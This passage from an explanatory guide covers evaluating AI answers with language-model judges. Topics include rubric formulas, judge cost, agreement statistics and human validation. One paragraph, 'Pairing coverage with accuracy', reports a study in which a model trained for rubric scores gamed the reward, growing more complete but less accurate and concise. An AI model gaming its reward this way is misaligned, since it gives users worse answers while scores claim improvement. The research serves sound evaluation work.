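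Gao and colleagues' judge labels each key point but then turns the labels into a score from 1 to 4. A review gets a 4 if it clearly addresses at least 75% of the points and a 3 if it addresses roughly 50% to 75%. This discards a lot of information, since a 4 could mean 76% coverage or 100%. When 21 models wrote about the strengths of papers from the text alone, their average scores all fell between 3.36 and 3.90, so the best models must have received a 4 on most papers.

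### How much the choice of judge matters

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested whether cheap models can grade exams. Lin's software turns published exams into benchmarks. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each exam once to extract the questions and rubrics, and cheaper models do all the grading. Each rubric contains the official answer and, where the exam board publishes them, criteria with defined levels. The judge picks a level for each criterion, which is similar to marking points on a reference list but with more than two or three possible marks for each.

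The experiment used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, from a one-point physics question to a 25-point Chinese essay. The six judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers). The same six also answered the questions. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, and each judge graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

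Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Each answer is one model's reply to one question, so the 95.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions. Judges can agree about those differences and still disagree about which of two models answered better.

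Lin's main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than differences between judges. The ICC was 0.922 for all six judges and 0.913 for the two cheapest alone. It was only 0.813 for the most expensive pair Lin tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort. The sample is too small to show that expensive judges are worse. The 95% confidence interval for the six-judge ICC runs from 0.815 to 0.966.

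Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its answers' average score from 79.0% to 93.4%. When Luna was the judge, the same change moved the average mark it gave by only 0.1 percentage points.

### What the judges needed from the rubric

Lin then took the twelve questions with the most detailed rubrics and removed parts of the rubric. The same judges graded the same answers again:

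| What the judges saw with the question and answer | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. When the official answer was removed as well, the judges gave higher marks and were less reliable. Effort then mattered too. Luna's marks differed from the consensus under the full rubric by an average of 14.3 points at low effort and 11.4 at high effort.

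When the judge has no key, Lin writes, "grading turns back into answering", so the damage depended on whether the judge could work out the answer itself. On a math question and one of the civics questions, the answers' scores were as far apart as before. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the spread shrank to about a third of what it had been.

This result supports listing claims instead of topics, since a claim such as "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms" serves the same purpose as Lin's official key. An evaluator still needs the list, because replacing it with a model answer would lose the separate marks.

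The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria alone left the judges with no guidance for grading them. The essays' scores also barely differed under any condition, so a change would have been hard to detect. Lin's figures on the spread of scores come from only five questions.

No human graded the answers, which is the bigger limitation. The judges scored the blank and official sheets correctly, but for the answers in between, the study measures only whether models agree with one another, and they could agree but be wrong. All the questions also come from exams in one country, where exam boards had already decided what a good answer contains, so the study's reference lists are more authoritative than most.

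### Choosing a judge

Results are less encouraging in studies that have human marks for comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, one of Lin's two models, grade chemistry answers against a checklist of required points, and it agreed with the teaching assistants' marks 77.8% of the time. On HealthBench's medical criteria, it agreed with the majority of human raters 70.4% of the time. The other two low-priced judges agreed with the human marks between 76% and 80% of the time on both datasets.

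Rao and Callison-Burch also found that, on all seven of their datasets with graded scales, the models agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The human labels contain mistakes too, and the raters may have followed conventions that the models' rubrics left out. Still, Lin's results could be misleading, because the judges would also differ very little if they all made the same mistakes.

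Paying more may not fix those mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the marking at high reasoning effort and with a more expensive model from each company, and their main conclusions did not change. The approximate cost of 5,003 marks, one per call, works out as follows from their figures:

| Judge | Default effort | High effort | Same company's higher-priced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | $2.30 | $15 |
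| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20 | $43 | $62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | $5.90 | $4.20 |

For Google and DeepSeek, the higher-priced model was also older, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. But the most expensive of the "cheap" judges costs eleven times as much as the least expensive, so an evaluator can save a lot of money by comparing several of them against a small set of human marks.

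Lin's judges are cheap compared with their makers' best models but not necessarily small, and Lin notes that the study doesn't show how much weaker a judge could be. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, matched the majority of a panel of five larger judges on 71% of marks, compared with 86% for GPT-5. Neither model was on the panel.

The accuracy gap between judges depends on how much they have to work out. When Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas", Gemma 3 4B was right 89% of the time and GPT-5 91%. When the judges had to predict whether code would pass a test, Gemma was right 46% of the time and GPT-5 97%. This fits Lin's experiment without the official answers. A cheap judge is reasonable when the list states the facts and the judge only has to find them in the response, but risky when it has to solve the problem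 first.

Some reasoning may help a judge even if more of it doesn't. On the same program-verified criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84% of the time at its default setting and 92% at low effort, with no further gain at medium or high. Lin did find that more effort makes a judge more consistent. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 8.0 percentage points at low effort and 3.8 at high effort. These differences mostly cancel out when scores are averaged over many responses, but 8 points could decide whether one student passes.

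In Lin's study, 73% of repeated marks were identical, and averaging three rounds of grading changed none of the main results. Repetition is more useful for catching occasional blunders. On three of 288 occasions, a judge gave an official answer less than 90% of full marks. Each time the score was zero, and the same judge gave the same answer full marks in both of its other rounds.

A decision model is even cheaper. It returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no text. One called Jev produced all 5,003 of Rao and Callison-Burch's marks for about six cents. In 27 comparisons with the three low-priced language models, it was significantly less accurate in four and significantly more accurate in four. But Jev can't quote the response, so checking a mark means rereading the response. Passing its uncertain marks to a language model gained little accuracy. When Jev was confidently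 wrong on the graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time.

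## Turning the marks into a score

In the triangle trade example, GPT-4o marked two of the five points as covered, two as partly covered and one as not covered, so the simplest coverage score is 2/5, or 0.40. The score depends on how much credit a partly covered point earns and which points count.

### Four scores from the same marks

The score of 0.40 uses strict matching, in which a partly covered point earns nothing. Four of the five points are vital and the answer fully covers two of them, so strict matching over the vital points alone gives 2/4, or 0.50. Pradeep and colleagues used this vital-only score as their main measure for TREC 2024, and the organizers of the TREC 2025 RAG track kept it.

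With half credit for partly covered points, the answer earns 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 points out of 5, or 0.60. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, also define a weighted score in which an okay point counts half as much as a vital one:

> weighted score = (credit on vital points + 0.5 × credit on okay points) / (number of vital points + 0.5 × number of okay points)

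With half credit, the score is 2.75/4.5, or 0.61. The same five marks therefore give scores from 0.40 to 0.61 depending on the formula, so a published coverage score is hard to interpret without it.

A system's overall score is the mean of its scores on the queries. All queries count equally, so one point on a list of five affects the overall score three times as much as one point on a list of fifteen.

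### The same answer on a different list

A NIST assessor marked the same answer against the human-edited list. Pradeep and colleagues print five sample points from that list, and the answer covers only one, that African rulers sold slaves to European traders. It scores 1/5 over all five points but 1/1 over vital points alone, because the point it covers is the only vital one in the sample.

These sets of five are samples, not full lists. The full lists have 15 and 18 points, and Pradeep and colleagues print every mark, so all the scores can be worked out:

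| Score | Machine list, 5 sampled | Machine list, all 15 | Edited list, 5 sampled | Edited list, all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points, strict | 2/5 = 0.40 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| Vital points, strict | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| All points, half credit | 3/5 = 0.60 | 9.5/15 = 0.63 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| Weighted, half credit | 2.75/4.5 = 0.61 | 7.5/12 = 0.63 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

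The perfect score was due to chance in the sample. On the full edited list, the answer covers one vital point out of six. The two full lists still give very different vital-only scores, 0.44 and 0.17.

Some of this gap comes from the marking, because GPT-4o marked the machine list and a human assessor marked the edited one. Both lists contain the identical point "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts". GPT-4o credited it and the assessor did not, perhaps because the answer mentions the coast but no forts. If the assessor had credited it, the vital-only score on the edited list would have doubled.

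The full answer says that the rulers received "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe". The assessor counted the firearms point as covered, but GPT-4o counted it as only partly covered. The assessor seems to be right, and correcting GPT-4o's mark would raise the strict score on the five machine-written points from 0.40 to 0.60.

### Partial credit and overlapping points

Half credit changes the total more when the judge often marks points "partly covered", as GPT-4o does. On Pradeep and colleagues' 36 edited lists, GPT-4o marked 27.2% of points as fully covered and NIST's assessors marked 35.6%, so with strict matching GPT-4o's total is about 8 percentage points lower. With half credit, the totals are 36.6% and 38.9%, about 2 points apart. On the 20 handwritten lists, half credit shrinks the gap from 9 points to 2.

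This is a reason to use half credit with a judge like GPT-4o when the level of the score matters. It doesn't show that the individual marks are better, since two graders can reach the same total by crediting different points. Half credit also favors vague responses, because one that hints at every point gets 0.50, the same as one that fully makes half of them. Strict matching is better when a point is useless without its details, as when a response names the right drug but the wrong dose.

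The TREC 2025 organizers added a score that limits the effect of overlapping points. They assign each point to a subtopic of the query and count a subtopic as covered if the response fully covers at least one of its points. Their worked example, about the role of sports in society, has five points under four subtopics. The response fully covers one point on athletes' pay and one on social cohesion, so it covers 2/4 subtopics, although it fully covers only one of the three vital points. Two of the five points are about business, and making both would add no more to the score than making one. The drawback is that a single easy point can earn credit for a whole subtopic.

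### Weights and penalties

Lists with negative weights for faults need a rule for combining rewards and penalties. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, subtract the penalties and divide by the most that a response could earn:

> net score = (positive weight earned − penalties incurred) / total positive weight

A response that makes every point and commits no faults scores 1, and a bad enough response scores below zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault that the response avoids:

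> avoided-fault score = (positive weight earned + penalties avoided) / (total positive weight + total penalties)

The avoided-fault score always stays between 0 and 1, but it has the same drawback as rewriting faults as positive criteria. If a list has 10 points of rewards and 10 of penalties, an empty response gets a net score of 0 but an avoided-fault score of 0.50, because it commits no faults.

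On any single list, the two formulas rank responses in the same order, because both depend only on the weight earned minus the penalties incurred. They can rank systems differently once scores are averaged over questions with different lists. Suppose two systems each answer a question about hay fever and a question about a child's fever. The hay fever list has 10 points of rewards and no penalties, and the child's fever list has 10 points of rewards and 10 of penalties. System A earns 4 on hay fever and 9 on the child's fever, and incurs no penalties. System B earns 7 and 9, but recommends aspirin for the child, which carries a penalty of 4.

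| Formula | System | Hay fever | Child's fever | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | A | 4/10 = 0.40 | 9/10 = 0.90 | **0.65** |
| Net score | B | 7/10 = 0.70 | (9 − 4)/10 = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Avoided-fault score | A | 4/10 = 0.40 | (9 + 10)/20 = 0.95 | 0.675 |
| Avoided-fault score | B | 7/10 = 0.70 | (9 + 6)/20 = 0.75 | **0.725** |

The aspirin lowers System B's score on that question by 0.40 under the net score but by only 0.20 under the avoided-fault score, where the penalties also enlarge the denominator. The more faults a list includes, the less each one lowers the avoided-fault score. The net score is therefore safer for a list with serious faults. The choice makes no difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where the two formulas are identical because all the weights are positive.

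### Requiring a minimum

An average lets a response make up for any omission by covering something else. Threshold scoring limits this by giving no credit until the response covers enough of the list. In ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 10 of the 30 criteria, roughly the average that physicians' own answers met:

> threshold score = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or 0 if the response meets fewer than 10

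A response that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores 0.05, one that meets 15 scores 0.29, and one that meets all 30 scores 1.

The threshold draws attention to weak responses. Of the 27,500 responses from 11 models, 2,608 met eight or nine criteria, which would score 27% or 30% under a plain average. In 160 of the 2,500 cases, no model met ten criteria. One of these cases was a patient on cancer immunotherapy with suspected lung inflammation, where every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps.

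Zheng and colleagues also emphasize that GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average but had a threshold score of 32.9%. The formula would produce a gap about this large even if every response had reached the threshold, because 52.1% is 15.6 criteria, and a response that met 15.6 criteria would score about 32%. The gap therefore doesn't show that many responses collect scattered points without reaching the threshold, which is how they interpret it. The threshold score also ranked the 11 models in the same order as the plain average.

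A minimum count doesn't protect safety-critical points, either. A response about chest pain could meet ten criteria and never tell the patient to call an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues say that their score is not a clinical pass mark. To protect safety-critical points, the evaluator has to fail any response that omits one of them, regardless of what else it covers. This is better than an average when nothing else in the response could make up for the omission. An average makes more sense for a history question, where an extra fact is just a small improvement.

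If a response must make every required point to pass, the judge's mistakes will fail more good responses. If a judge recognizes each of three required points 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a response that makes all three will pass only 73% of the time. The list of required points should therefore be short, and a person should check the responses that fail.

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, argue that a weighted sum can't express rules like these, or conditions such as "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, penalize amoxicillin". They had language models turn written criteria into short programs that mark and score responses without a judge. On HealthBench, the best program picked the better of two responses 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge that used the written criteria, so neither did much better than chance. An evaluator could still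 use a judge to assign the marks and a program to combine them.

### Pairing coverage with accuracy

Because coverage ignores errors that the list doesn't mention, a model that learns from the score can get worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to earn high rubric scores from a fairly reliable judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model improved mostly in completeness and got worse in factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

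One remedy is to check separately whether the sources that a response cites support its sentences. The TREC 2025 RAG track scores each sentence as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose a response has one sentence with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation. Dividing the total, 1.5, by the two citations gives 0.75, and dividing it by the three sentences gives 0.50. A system could raise the per-citation figure by citing sources only for its safest sentences, but that would lower the per-sentence figure. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses a per-citation measure and also divides the number of covered points by the number of sentences, which discourages padding.

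Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, combine coverage and support into one number, their harmonic mean:

> F1 = 2 × coverage × support / (coverage + support)

Here support is the share of sentences that their citations back up, and each citation has to support the whole sentence on its own. A point counts as covered only if the sentence that makes it is supported in this way. Auto-ARGUE, a program that automates a framework from *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), marked the longer reports using Llama 3 70B as the judge.

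The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't make up for poor support with high coverage. Three systems from the evaluation that Dietz and Yang entered, which also used Auto-ARGUE, show the effect:

| System | Coverage | Support | Plain average | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High coverage, almost no support | 0.469 | 0.036 | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| Low coverage, high support | 0.149 | 0.934 | 0.54 | 0.228 |
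| Dietz and Yang's best | 0.470 | 0.965 | 0.72 | 0.586 |

By coverage alone, the systems in the top and bottom rows are practically tied. (It is unclear how the system in the top row earned so much coverage with so few supported sentences, if points without support were supposed to earn nothing.)

The reported F1 scores are lower than the scores we get by applying the formula to the average coverage and support in the table. For Dietz and Yang's best system, the formula gives 0.63. The reported scores are probably lower because the evaluation computes F1 for each topic and then averages the results. For example, a system with perfect coverage and no support on one topic, and the reverse on another, gets an F1 of 0 on both, even though its average coverage and support are each 0.50.

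Support measures agreement with the cited source, so a sentence that accurately repeats a false source still gets full support. True sentences without citations get none, so responses without citations need a separate fact check. F1 also weights coverage and support equally, which may not suit the task, so both numbers are worth publishing next to any combined score. In the *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), the best report-writing systems scored close to 0.9 on the main measure, but the highest coverage was below 0.5.

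## Checking the judge against people

In the triangle trade example, changing one disputed mark could double a score. To find out how often a judge marks a point incorrectly, an evaluator can ask people to mark some of the same responses.

### Drawing and marking a sample

The sample should include weak and strong responses from every system in the comparison. The judge can give false credit only for missing points, and a sample from a few good systems would contain few of them. If people mark 20 points as not covered and the judge credits four of them, its false credit rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 44%. With 100 such points and 20 false credits, the interval is 13% to 29%. Mistakes on the same response are often correlated, so marking ten points on each of 20 responses is more informative than marking 20 points on each of ten.

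At least two people then mark each response, using the same definitions as the judge. They work separately and don't see the judge's marks or which system wrote the response. The evaluator measures how well the people agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with them. If two physicians agree on only 75% of marks, a judge that agrees with each of them 75% of the time does about as well as a third physician would.

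A pilot round helps people agree on what the definitions mean. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators first did a 350-task pilot and had to reach 80% accuracy before continuing. If the evaluator also uses human marks to improve the judge's prompt, the final check needs a fresh sample, because a prompt that fits one set of marks may do worse on others.

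### Why people should mark first

Asking people to correct the judge's marks is faster than asking them to mark from scratch, but it can hide the judge's errors because people in a hurry tend to accept what they see. Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this the rubber-stamp effect. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of marks and a reviewer notices and corrects half of these errors. The reviewer's final marks will agree with the judge's 90% of the time, so the judge's error rate will appear to be 10%.

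If reviewers see only the marks that the judge gave with low confidence, they will miss any errors it made with high confidence. Such errors may be common if the judge's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

Dietz proposes that people decide what matters and the model only look for it. In the prototype, an expert reads anonymized responses, highlights passages and writes notes. An expert reading about avocado farming in Mexico, for example, notes a "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". A model, which can't add points of its own, rewrites the note as a question that a judge can use and shows which responses would earn credit for it.

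This keeps people from approving the list without scrutiny, but the judge still assigns the marks, so someone has to check those blind. The prototype also shows experts the resulting ranking and lets them change the weights. That could help them find a badly worded point, but it could also lead them to adjust the list until their favorite system wins.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of marks on which two markers give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. In this made-up example, a person and a judge each mark the same 200 points:

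| | Person: covered | Person: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: covered | 174 | 14 | 188 |
| Judge: not covered | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The judge and the person agree on 180 of 200 marks, so raw agreement is 0.90. A program that marked every point as covered without reading the response would also get 0.90, because the person marked only 20 points as missing. The judge credited 14 of those 20, so it is only slightly better than that program at finding omissions.

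Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "covered" marks:

> kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge marks 94% of points as covered and the person marks 90%. By chance, they would both say "covered" 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6% of the time and both say "not covered" 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 85.2%. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.32. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. A widely used scale calls values of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

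Macro F1 also reveals the problem. For each kind of mark, F1 is twice the number of times both markers gave it, divided by the total number of times either marker gave it:

> F1 for "covered" = 2 × 174 / (188 + 180) = 0.95
>
> F1 for "not covered" = 2 × 6 / (12 + 20) = 0.38

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, here 0.66, so a judge can't score high on it by always giving the more common mark.

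Kappa depends on how common each mark is as well as on how good the judge is. A judge that correctly marks 90% of covered points and 90% of missing points has a kappa of 0.80 when half the points are covered, but only 0.59 when 90% are covered. Comparing the judge's kappa with the kappa between people on the same sample is therefore safer than comparing it with a figure from another study. Publishing the full table lets readers compute whichever measure they prefer.

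With more than two possible marks, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between "covered" and "not covered" more heavily than one between "covered" and "partly covered". Many studies report a correlation instead, but a correlation is unaffected by a judge's consistent harshness or leniency. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 lower than people do. Its correlation with their scores could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

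Evaluators who mainly want to rank systems use Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair:

> tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With 45 systems there are 990 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.90 means that the two rankings order 95% of them the same way.

### How AutoNuggetizer compared with NIST's assessors

Pradeep and colleagues compared AutoNuggetizer's fully automatic scores with human scores for 45 systems on the 56 topics whose lists NIST's assessors had edited or written by hand. The assessor who prepared a topic's list also marked the responses on that topic, without seeing the model's marks.

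| Fully automatic scores compared with | Topics | Tau on vital points | Tau on all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks on human-edited lists | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| The same, with fewer topics | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Human marks on handwritten lists | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.887 means the two rankings order roughly 56 of the 990 pairs of systems differently, and a tau of 0.727 means about 135. The smaller number of topics explains some of the drop, since cutting the edited lists to 20 topics lowers tau to 0.826. The rest may come from the machine drafts' influence on the assessors who edited them.

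Agreement was much lower when the researchers ranked the systems separately on each topic. The average tau within a topic ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the lists and the score, so the rankings put roughly a quarter to a third of system pairs in different orders. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores are inadequate for detailed debugging of individual answers.

Some of this disagreement comes from the lists. When GPT-4o marked responses against the assessors' edited lists instead of its own, the average tau within a topic rose from 0.490 to 0.662 on vital points. Marking takes much of the assessors' time, so Pradeep and colleagues suggest that people could prepare the lists and leave the marking to the model.

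Their counts also make it possible to work out how often GPT-4o's individual marks were wrong, if the assessors were right. The following figures use strict matching:

| | Edited lists | Handwritten lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o credits a point that the assessor credited | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o credits a point that the assessor did not | 5% | 4% |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.66 |

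GPT-4o's main error was failing to credit points that responses had covered. It had marked at least 45% of these missed points "partly covered" on the edited lists and at least 67% on the handwritten lists, so a clearer definition of that mark might prevent many of these errors.

Only one person marked each topic, so the study can't show how well two assessors would have agreed. A kappa of 0.65 could be close to the best that any second marker would achieve, or well below it.

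### Why rankings can be right when single scores are wrong

Suppose System A really covers 50% of the points on every topic, System B covers 40%, and the judge's score for each response has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On one topic, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the judge scores the better system higher only 68% of the time. When the scores are averaged over 36 topics, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 3.5 points, and the judge ranks the systems correctly more than 99% of the time.

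Short lists make rankings within a topic even less reliable. With six vital points, a strict score can take only seven values, so many of the 45 systems must tie, and one changed mark can move a system past many others.

A high tau over whole systems is therefore weak evidence that a judge marks well. POURPRE, the program from 2005 that only counted shared words, reached 0.88 for TREC 2003, about the same as AutoNuggetizer's 0.887. The systems and questions were different, so the two graders aren't necessarily equally good, but a grader can reach a tau that high just by counting shared words.

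Averaging also reduces only random errors. If a judge gives System B an undeserved 12 points on every topic, perhaps because of B's style, B's average will be 12 points too high no matter how many topics there are, which can put B ahead of a better System A. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the judge's average score with the human average separately for each system.

### How close other judges come to people

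In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked two physicians to mark responses to 50 medical cases against 292 criteria. Macro F1 was 0.89 between the two physicians and 0.76 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians. These figures suggest that a second physician would have been a clearly better judge than the model.

Yan and colleagues also compared marking criterion by criterion with direct scoring. The criterion-by-criterion scores correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, while a judge's direct scores correlated at 0.26 and tended to be too high. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.54 runs from about 0.31 to 0.71. The physicians' scores came from the same criteria, which gives criterion-by-criterion marking an advantage.

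On HealthBench's physician-labeled criteria, one judge had a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Han and colleagues found a similar result with their reference answers. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801, and a few of the 54 judges tested scored slightly higher, including Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813.

A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other doesn't necessarily understand the task better than they do. If three people each give the right mark 90% of the time and make independent errors, any two of them agree only 82% of the time, while a judge that always gave the right mark would agree with each of them 90% of the time. But a judge could also exceed the rate of agreement between people by following a simple rule that usually matches the majority. Han and colleagues caution that unusually high agreement may reflect oversimplification.

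Some studies make the test easier by leaving out the hard cases. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's choices between two medical answers with clinicians' choices on 576 pairs, using only pairs on which all the clinicians had agreed. Kappa was 0.583, or 0.715 without ties. On the question of which answer was safer, kappa was only 0.311, but the clinicians agreed with each other about as little (0.306), so a better judge might not have helped.

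*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) used a judge to score answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered an expert's main teaching points. The judge gave exactly the same score as the expert for 55 of 100 answers and was within one point for 92, with a weighted kappa of 0.655. Being within one point is a loose standard on a six-value scale, since a judge that always gave a 2 would meet it for every answer the expert scored 1, 2 or 3. Only one expert scored the answers. The researchers also seem to have used the same 100 answers to improve the judge's prompt, so its agreement on new answers may be lower.

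### A judge that missed failing answers

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, found much worse agreement. Three language models took the entrance exam for the Polish body that rules on public procurement disputes. In the written part, each had to draft a legal judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the drafts. GPT-4o had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50.

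| Author of the draft | Committee's score out of 100 | GPT-4o's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The largest disagreement was about the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The committee gave each of the three drafts zero, and GPT-4o gave each 28. The committee found that the drafts cited irrelevant or nonexistent law, although they looked professional at first glance. GPT-4o's scores for style and language were within a point of the committee's for two of the drafts.

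Karp and colleagues conclude that model grading isn't reliable enough to use alone in law. Three drafts and one judge can't establish that in general, and GPT-4o was already an older model at the time. The criteria were also much broader than points on a reference list. GPT-4o had to score whether a draft used "existing, necessary and applicable laws" rather than check whether it applied a particular article to a particular fact. A list of such points might have produced scores closer to the committee's, but Karp and colleagues didn't test one.

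This result raises a question about Lin's exam study, which had no human marks. Lin notes that the essays in that study may have received similar scores because they were equally good or because the judges couldn't tell them apart. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o's scores differed by only five points on drafts that the committee scored 29 points apart.

### Repeatable marks can still be wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks of pairwise comparisons, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with raw agreement of 0.849.

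Chance agreement explains only a small part of the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one-third, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. At that rate, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, far above 0.511. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. If kappa includes those pairs, raw agreement on all pairs would be about 0.67. On RewardBench, where one response in each pair is the labeled winner, the average gap was only about 10 points. Raw agreement still overstated how well the judges did on MT-Bench, but the gap won't necessarily be 33 to 41 points on other tasks.

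The study also measured whether judges gave the same verdict when they saw the same pair again. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, the highest of the judges tested for it. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing one position 19 percentage points more often than an even split would give. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. A judge would be perfectly repeatable if it always picked the first response or marked every point on a list as covered.

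Results on one benchmark poorly predicted results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on which response is correct. The difference in rank is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close together that a small change in kappa could move a judge several places. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one of preferences and one of correctness. For grading with a list, a sample of the evaluator's own responses is more relevant than either benchmark.

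All of these verdicts were pairwise, and the researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the seven models that had it. The gaps may be larger or smaller for judges that reason or that mark one point at a time.

### Cheap tests with known answers

Before paying for human marks, an evaluator can give the judge responses whose scores are already known. An empty response should score zero, and the official answer, if there is one, should score close to full marks. Lin used both tests, and the judges passed almost every time. The official-answer test also detected a worse rubric. When Lin removed the official answer and the criteria from the rubric, the official answer's average score fell from about 99% to 95.7%.

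These tests catch serious faults, such as a program that reads "not covered" as "covered", or a judge that gives credit for nothing. But they are much easier than normal marking. An empty response contains no related statements that the judge could wrongly credit, and an official answer often uses the same words as the list. Eight of Lin's 24 questions had no official answer.

A good response to a different question makes a harder test. For the triangle trade list, this could be a response about how the trade affected British ports. It would use many of the same words but make few or none of the points about African rulers, and a person could quickly check any point that the judge credited. Another option is to take a good response, delete the only sentence that makes one of the required points, and see whether the mark changes.

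### When the judge changes

The same responses can score differently under different judges. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared a medically trained version of a model called EuroLLM-9B with the original. The trained version won 34.2% of comparisons with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, 50.5% with Gemma-4-31B and 70.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. Depending on the judge, the training appeared to make the model worse, make no difference or make it much better. For four of the other five models, the results from all three judges showed that training improved the model.

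The differences can be much smaller when judges grade against a detailed rubric. The average score for the same answers ranged from 84.5% to 88.9% across Lin's twelve judge settings. That 4.4-point gap could still reverse a close comparison if different judges scored the two systems.

Evaluators who publish scores should therefore name the exact version of the judge and include the prompt. That may not be enough, because companies sometimes update the models they host without telling users, as Norman and colleagues note. An evaluator can keep a fixed set of responses with human marks and run the judge on it again before each new round of grading. If the judge has changed, the evaluator should regrade the old responses so that the scores in a comparison come from the same judge.

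The software around the judge can also affect scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts this effect as part of a judge's reliability, and tracks whether a program could read each verdict and how it handled those it couldn't. If a program treats every unreadable reply as "not covered", a judge that formats its replies poorly will appear strict.

### Correcting the score

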